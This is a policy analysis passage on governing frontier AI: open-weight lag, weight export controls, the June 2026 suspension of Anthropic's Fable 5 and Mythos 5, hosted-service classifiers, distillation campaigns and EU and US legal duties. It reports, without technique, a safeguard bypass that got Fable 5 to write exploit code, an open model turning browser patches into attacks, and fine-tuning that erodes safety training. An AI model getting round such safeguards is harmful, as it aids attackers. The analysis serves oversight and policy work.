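Other groups get similar results for general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months. It compares models by the longest tasks they can complete about half the time, measuring each task by how long it takes a person.

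The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks with no active defenders. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and almost seven months older on the networks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but considers it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for its successor, GLM-5.3.

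| Measurement | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models from 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed, but Barry's later figure comes from a different test. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At the closed models' pace, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If both trends continued, open models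 would catch up in about 11 months. That is unlikely if open developers rely partly on learning from closed models' answers (distillation), because they would have less to learn as they caught up.

The gap could also widen if developers stopped publishing. Meta published LLaMA's successors but offers Muse Spark, a newer model, only as a service. Alibaba has published many models but not the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus. But Mozilla notes that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026.

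### What a few months are worth

Keeping closed weights secret currently delays free access to similar abilities by roughly three to seven months. Whether that is enough time depends on what people use it for. A software company can often fix a known flaw within weeks, though its customers may take much longer to install the fix. But nobody is likely to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine in four months.

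AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders. Defenders can use this time only if they have access to the closed model, so a developer gives them more of it by granting access before the public release. The real gap may also be longer than the measured one because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have had private models at the same level earlier.

Faster progress makes a lag of a few months more significant. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that abilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, rather than every eight as before. By that measure, a model four months behind the leader used to have about 70% of its ability and now has at most half. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that it can't predict from its results whether open models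 will make similar jumps.

The short gap also means that security does the most good before and just after a model's release, which is another reason to start with internal models. Defenders lose the whole window if a thief publishes a leading model on the day of its release, but if the thief publishes it six months later, much of the harm would probably have been possible anyway with an open-weight model. A lead of a few months may still be very valuable to a government trying to stay ahead of a rival, provided that it can repeat that lead with each new generation.

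### The US attempt to control exports of weights

In January 2025 the US government tried to control exports of model weights as it does chips. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Published weights were exempt, so a developer might have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one company in India but not to publish them online.

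US export rules generally don't cover published information, and restricting the publication of model weights would have raised constitutional questions about free speech. The government also saw little point in controlling closed models weaker than the best open model, since foreigners could already download a better one.

The threshold was a poor guide to ability, however. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, well above the threshold, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, below it. Yet GPT-5 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general ability. So does Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026 that took about 1% as much computing to train as Grok 4. The differences in score are all within the margin of error, but scores this close are enough to show that a controlled model could be no better than an uncontrolled one.

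The control on weights was never really tested, because the Trump administration gave up enforcing the rule two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline. BIS abolished it by rule in November 2026.

Attention had moved from exports to releases. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from July that officials were negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and who could access advanced models. One option for such a standard would be to hold back a closed model only if it was clearly more capable than the best open one. That would avoid pointless delays, but since the best open models are Chinese, it would let Chinese developers decide how strict the American standard was.

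By August the White House had a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it exempted open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the White House asked developers to submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

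The exemption is backwards in one respect, because a test before publication is the last chance to stop an open model, whereas a developer can still fix or withdraw a closed one after release. The exemption is easier to defend while American open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, because the government will usually have tested something stronger already. It would become a serious gap if an American company published a model as good as the best closed ones.

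### The encryption precedent

Critics of controls on weights often cite US export controls on encryption. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies could generally export only deliberately weakened versions. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned it to rebuild the software. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

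The controls had some effect, because ordinary people abroad used whatever encryption came with their web browser, and for years that was the weak version. But anyone with a strong reason to hide something could get PGP, so the policy worked worst against the people it was meant for. It also left many websites vulnerable. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force them to use the old weakened encryption.

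A new export rule would be as unlikely to get back published weights as it would the encryption program PGP. Unpublished weights are easier to control than encryption was. A good programmer who understood the mathematics could write an encryption program from scratch, and many foreigners did, but producing a leading model takes a huge number of chips. Only a few companies can do it, so a government can deal with each of them before anything spreads. Strong encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so its spread did a lot of good, which may not be true of a model that is very good at attacking computers.

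### The case for openness and the marginal-risk test

Users benefit from much of what a developer loses by publishing weights. AISI notes that a hospital or a government can run the model on its own machines, where nobody else can change or withdraw it and the data never has to leave the building. People can also adapt the model to needs that no large company would pay for. Mozilla gives the examples of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and of East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on a phone with no signal.

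Openness also helps safety research and spreads power more widely. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study what filtering does, and some of AISI's research requires access to weights. Defenders of open models add that the models help protect against attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Papadatos, a critic quoted there, considers this argument overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

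The marginal-risk test estimates how much harm a published model could enable beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools, after allowing for existing defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and other researchers proposed a detailed version in 2024. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds very little risk, since anyone can already find that out.

A recent test makes publishing model weights harder to defend. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before most users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Skilled hackers could already do this, so the marginal risk depends on how many more people can now afford it and how much faster they can work. A closed model could probably do it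 too, but its developer might notice and ban the user.

The result of the test also depends on which model is used for comparison. Chinese open models are about three months ahead of American ones, so an American company can often say truthfully that its model adds little risk. For the same reason, a ban that applied only to American open-weight models would leave the best open model just as available as before. But if every developer compares its model only with the best one already published, many small increases in risk can each pass the test even if their combined effect would fail it. Twenty releases that each added 5% to the risk would multiply it by more than two and a half.

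## Access to models through a hosted service

Customers of a hosted model never hold its weights, so the provider can refuse a request, tighten the safeguards quickly or close an account. But the provider often knows little about the people behind the accounts.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer at a small security firm asks Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, to look for flaws in some code. The firm's software sends the request with a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the firm's account. The provider checks that the key is valid and that the account hasn't exceeded its request limit. The provider may also have checked the firm's identity when the firm signed up. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic's privacy policy provides for collecting identity documents only in certain circumstances.

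Classifiers then examine the request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that look for potentially harmful tasks. If they let the request through, the model answers or declines, depending on its training, and classifiers check the answer too. When classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The provider also logs the exchange so it can search for signs of misuse later and suspend the account if it finds any.

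| Step | What the provider controls | What it can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Who gets a key, and how many requests they can send | Who is using the key, and on whose behalf |
| Input screening | Which requests reach the model | Whether the user owns the software they want to test |
| Model response | Which model answers, and what its training teaches it to refuse | What the user will do with the answer |
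| Output screening | Whether the answer goes out | Whether someone will combine it with answers from other accounts |
| Logging | What to keep, and for how long | What happens outside the service |
| Suspension | Whether the account still works | Whether the same person will open another one |

The firm's request would look much the same if it came from someone planning an attack. Anthropic therefore blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this policy a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

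Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Only about one flagged request in a hundred would be harmful. That may be acceptable if flagged requests are answered by a weaker model. But a provider that suspended accounts after a single flag would mostly suspend honest customers, so it has to wait for a pattern of flagged requests before suspending an account.

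Providers can use these controls for purposes other than preventing crime. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would continue to downgrade some requests, partly to stop people from using Claude to build competing models or to optimise chips made by US adversaries. Anthropic had changed its approach after a backlash over downgrading requests without telling users.

A provider can review past use only as far back as it keeps logs. *Beyond Training* lists a default retention period of 30 days at OpenAI, where some customers can opt out, and 60 or 90 days at Google, depending on the model. Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this caused real problems with customers.

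### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

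The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs an export licence without writing a rule for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

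Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or the use of a model over a network as an export. BIS's earlier opinions on remote access suggested that such use was not an export. It was also unclear why a regulation about particular countries should restrict a Canadian or a Dane. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The legal question may remain unresolved, because Commerce withdrew the directive within weeks and BIS's November rule on rented computing power avoids the question by requiring licences for the chips.

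Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address suggests a user's location but not their nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the restriction could also cover foreign employees whose requests reach the model through a company's internal tool or an autonomous agent. Nationality is even harder to verify in these cases because the provider sees only the company's API key.

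Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign nationals, a check that correctly identified 99% of those would still have missed a million. The company also had good reason to be cautious, because the Commerce Department had threatened it with criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*).

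### Was the danger real?

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

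If that is right, switching off Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep this particular ability from anyone. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and on 12 June officials couldn't rule out that the same technique would unlock something worse. But they could have asked for a pause or a fix first. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had requested either, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what would make it lift the restriction.

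Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. Proposing this criterion just after the dispute is convenient for Anthropic, but the criterion is sensible and much the same as the marginal-risk test for published weights.

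### How the restriction ended

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the directive in two letters. The first, on 26 June, let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It also covered the foreign employees of those institutions and those of Anthropic. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. The second letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

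| From | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

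Mythos 5 stayed restricted after the government withdrew the order requiring it. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other American and foreign partners. It had also promised officials early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. The government probably had more influence over Anthropic's releases after the dispute than before it.

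Access to a hosted model can end within hours, but the provider may not be able to choose whose access ends. The exemption of 26 June worked selectively because Commerce listed institutions and stopped asking about each employee's nationality. A provider can be selective among customers it has already vetted, but it can't vet hundreds of millions of other users at short notice.

Cutting everyone off also hurt people the government didn't mean to hurt. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered, and Semafor found European officials frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Customers who worry about another shutdown have a reason to prefer open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. The shutdown also couldn't take back the answers Fable 5 had given in its first three days.

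### Vetted users first

Developers can avoid some of this trouble by releasing a model in stages, starting with users they have checked. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first letter, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and planned a general release within weeks. OpenAI had limited the preview at the government's request but objected to making this the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and businesses. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI describes the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. "Voluntary" slightly overstates OpenAI's freedom to refuse, since the request came two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's models.

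OpenAI had earlier offered its security tools to a much larger group. According to Neowin, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified developers fuller use of GPT-5.5's security abilities, and the company was broadening access to thousands of developers while Anthropic restricted Mythos to a few companies. OpenAI reserved a more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for people who defend critical infrastructure.

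A larger group of partners can find and fix more flaws, but it is harder to vet, and more likely to include someone who lets in an outsider. A secret file is also more likely to leak as more people hold it. But unauthorized access is much easier to remedy than a leaked file, because the provider can cut off an outsider who has used the model without copying it.

Companies and governments may also disagree about which partners to trust. Semafor reports that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Such disagreements can arise even when both sides are careful, because a company checks whether a partner will use the model responsibly, while a government may also care about who owns the partner and who supplies it.

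### The voluntary testing framework

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
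- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- They can work with the government to choose those partners.

The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Commerce relied on such powers ten days later when it required Anthropic to obtain a licence. A developer can decline to take part in the framework, but it can't be sure how Commerce will use those powers next.

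The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in government systems could make those systems a target. The first gap was already visible on 24 June, when *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review while the White House was still urging Meta to join.

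Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Keeping the tests secret makes sense because attackers could learn from them, but the case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker.

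Longer testing before release also won't catch every flaw. Anthropic says that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The government still learned of a new bypass within three days of release. This is tolerable for a hosted model because the provider can add a classifier afterwards.

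### What leaves with the answers

A hosted service keeps a model's weights private, but a competitor can still use the model's answers to train its own, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, so the technique itself is legitimate. The dispute is over companies that distil someone else's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two main uses of Claude's answers. A company can train its model directly on good answers, or it can have Claude produce tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. DeepSeek also used Claude to score the attempts. Step-by-step reasoning is particularly valuable because it lets the new model learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

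Anthropic attributes the following campaigns to Chinese developers. It doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so these developers used fraudulent accounts and services that resell access.

| Disclosed | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
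| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, one campaign | 151 million | Not given |

The June figures come from a letter to two senators, which Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises the September disclosure, which names seven developers. The two Alibaba counts may overlap.

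The campaign described in the June letter ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day, which a programmer might send on an ordinary afternoon. The real daily rate was probably higher, because many accounts won't have lasted all 45 days. Still, a provider that looked at each account separately could easily have missed the campaign. According to Anthropic, the signs of such a campaign are that hundreds of accounts send variations of the same request and concentrate on a few narrow abilities. Some accounts also shared payment methods or sent their requests at coordinated times.

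### How much does the copying contribute?

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory (2026) describes this copying as the core of the companies' AI development strategy. Anthropic makes a somewhat weaker claim, that the rapid progress of such companies depends "in significant part" on American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

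Copying probably can't replace ordinary training, because it yields too little text. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, the 151 million exchanges contain about 150 billion tokens, less than a third of the 550 billion used to train the small experimental models with filtered biology data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 150 million tokens, though its campaigns against other American developers may have been larger.

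Volume is a poor measure of value, however, because a fairly small set of good examples can teach a model during post-training to write software or use tools. Anthropic found that the campaigns focused on these skills. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, so it evidently valued the answers.

Most likely, distillation saves these companies a good deal of time and money in post-training, but they still need capable researchers and a lot of chips. Calling distillation "core" seems too strong given the published evidence. Anthropic and the agencies may have better unpublished evidence, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim because it competes with these companies.

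A company needs advanced chips to use what it extracts through distillation, and Anthropic argues that this strengthens the case for chip controls. But distillation also weakens those controls, because it lets the company achieve more with each chip. Export controls on chips don't restrict the copying itself. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that current export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The theory behind the June directive might have covered it, if using a model over a network is an export. A licence requirement would add a penalty for companies that the US government can reach, but it wouldn't help a provider recognise a customer using a false name.

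Stronger measures also carry political risks. Freifeld reports that Commerce had held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

### What bans achieve

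Anthropic's own reports suggest that banning accounts has limited effect. When it closes an account in one of the large reselling networks, a new one replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February and again among the seven developers in its September disclosure, though the two disclosures may partly describe the same campaigns.

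Detection has come at very different times. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Alibaba's campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges and ended five days before the date of Anthropic's letter to the senators, though Anthropic may have noticed it much earlier. If a provider that keeps logs for 30 days noticed a campaign of that length only on its last day, it would already have lost the logs from the first two weeks.

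A simple model shows why faster bans may not help much. Suppose each account works for T days before the provider closes it, and the user needs d days to replace it. The user then keeps T/(T+d) of the capacity they would have had without bans.

| Days before a ban | Days to replace the account | Capacity kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |

With these invented numbers, catching accounts twice as fast achieves little, while making them harder to open cuts the campaign in half. This supports Anthropic's decision to tighten verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters exploit most. The drawback is that honest students and small companies also have to prove who they are. The model also overstates how persistent ordinary fraudsters are, since they have less money and patience than an AI company and may give up after a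 ban.

Even perfect verification wouldn't stop a company from buying other people's conversations. ClawBeat lists transcripts from third-party resellers among the sources in Anthropic's September disclosure, and Martindale describes this route as much harder to stop than direct campaigns. The requests come from genuine users, so a provider that examines them may find nothing wrong. The same Chinese companies can also learn from their own users' conversations, which no American provider sees unless someone feeds them into its model.

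A campaign may use several developers and cloud platforms at once, so providers can do more by working together. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

### Which measures are ready?

*Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of governing a model while it runs, using product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Commercial products already exist for fifteen of them.

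| Readiness | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | 15 | Account checks, usage records, output filters, rate limits, regional restrictions, suspension |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of which model produced an answer |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a model produced an answer, without revealing the model |
| Speculative | 1 | Monitoring the energy each request uses |

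The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven of them and agreed on five. "In commercial use" means only that the basic product exists, not that it would satisfy a regulator or withstand someone determined to get round it.

The paper rates each measure separately against different opponents, and some of the ratings look generous. For example, it lists rate limits as at least partly effective against every opponent they apply to, but the 26 exchanges a day in the Alibaba campaign would fall below almost any limit that paying customers would accept. Limits on a whole group of accounts would work better, if the provider can tell which accounts belong together.

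All seven enforcement measures are in commercial use, so a government could already require providers to filter answers, limit access or suspend users. Checking from outside that a provider has done so is harder. Three of the seven verification measures aren't ready, including both kinds of proof in the table, and several of the others rely on the provider's own reports. For example, a company can publish the results of a safety test, but an inspector can't yet confirm through the API that the model the company tested is the one its customers are using.

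This matters little when the provider is a company that wants to obey the law and can lose a great deal if an employee reports a violation, but much more when a government runs the model. *Beyond Training* finds none of the twenty measures adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that operates the service itself.

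## Legal duties on developers, modifiers and deployers

A legislature can regulate the new holder of a chip or model after it changes hands, because it imposes duties on organisations and can impose new ones at each transfer. This makes legislation well suited to assigning responsibility for harm, provided that a court can reach each holder. But legislation is slow. The EU's duties for AI in medical devices will start four years after the law containing them came into force, whereas the US order of June 2026 that shut down Anthropic's newest models took effect the day it was issued.

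### A hospital and its two suppliers

Suppose a developer trains a large general-purpose model. A software firm fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller dataset, so that it can read patients' records and suggest diagnoses. A hospital buys the result. All three have duties under the EU's AI Act. Diagnostic software normally needs an outside assessment under EU medical-device law, and this requirement also makes it a "high-risk" system under the AI Act.

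| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it; if it is among the most capable, also test it, reduce serious risks and secure it | 2 August 2025 |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test accuracy, write instructions, pass an assessment before selling | 2 August 2028 |
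| Hospital | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, put trained staff in charge, keep logs, report serious incidents | 2 August 2028 |

The software firm depends heavily on the developer's documentation. Developers of free open-weight models don't have to supply it unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A firm that builds on a smaller free model may therefore have less information than its competitors for meeting the same duties.

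The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation signed on 8 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that uses AI in medical devices could face both dates, because the Act's list of stand-alone uses includes ranking emergency patients by urgency. A tool that only drafts appointment letters would probably have no high-risk duties.

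Products already on sale get longer to comply. If the software firm lawfully sells one copy of its system before August 2028, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid large updates, even though the software may need correcting. Medical-device law still applies in the meantime. The original Act already let public authorities use older systems without bringing them into line until 2 August 2030, although Cooley lists that date as a new deadline for systems meant for public authorities.

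Different officials supervise the three parties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). National authorities gained their enforcement powers on the same day, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that in practice enforcement has to wait until each country has set up its authority. The Commission's AI Office also directly supervises some finished systems when the same company built both the system and its underlying model, but national regulators keep the lead in sectors such as policing and finance.

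The Act can also apply a single prohibition differently to providers and deployers, based on what each can know. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the provider did not intend the system to produce it. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to produce such material.

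### When a modifier becomes a provider

The software firm is the provider of the diagnostic system, but it takes on the developer's duties for the model only if it changes the model substantially. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 put the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the firm would have to use more than 10^25 on its own training, which would take almost ten months with 1,000 H100s at 40% of top speed. Hardly any software firm will do this, and the Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold.

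The amount of computing used for a modification is a poor measure of how much the modification matters. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much more capable while staying far below the one-third threshold.

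Removing safeguards is also cheap, and a firm can do it by accident. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened models' safety training. The hospital's supplier might not notice this, since it would test the model's diagnoses and not whether the model still refuses to explain how to make a poison. However, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of real harm from modified models. They suggest that this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm, and because journalists who report on misuse seldom look at the model behind it.

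Williams and colleagues consider three policies. Regulators could put duties directly on modifiers, require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. The number of modifiers makes direct regulation difficult. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They recommend issuing guidance and regulating the original developers first, then adding duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

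This is sensible for models behind an API, where the developer can limit what customers change. It works much less well for published weights. There, a duty on the modifier may be the only one left to impose, and a hobbyist who removes the safeguards under a false name will ignore it.

The Act has a separate rule for finished systems that doesn't depend on computing. An organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. If the hospital buys a tool for summarising letters and starts using it to decide which emergency patients to see first, it becomes a provider and must document and test software it didn't build.

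*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) criticised this rule while the Act was still a draft. It argued that a customer can't meet requirements about how someone else trained a model, so the customer has an incentive to pretend to meet them, while the company that controls the technology avoids them. The final Act partly addresses this by giving developers of general-purpose models duties of their own and obliging the original provider of a system to help the new one with information and technical access. But a supplier can avoid the duty to help by stating clearly that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and most suppliers presumably will.

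### American laws for the largest developers

Three US states have passed laws that apply only to the top of the AI supply chain. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
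| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither the software firm nor the hospital would have duties under these laws, which concern catastrophes rather than wrong diagnoses. The large developers they cover can afford lawyers and auditors, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A laboratory that gives its weights away may earn very little from a very capable model, and if it is in China, a New York court may be unable to collect a fine even if the law applied.

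The state fines are small too. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company right at the threshold. The EU could fine a developer with revenue of €20 billion up to €600 million. The Illinois audits may be the most important difference between the state laws, because the rest of the system depends largely on what developers choose to write about themselves.

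### Models that stay inside the company

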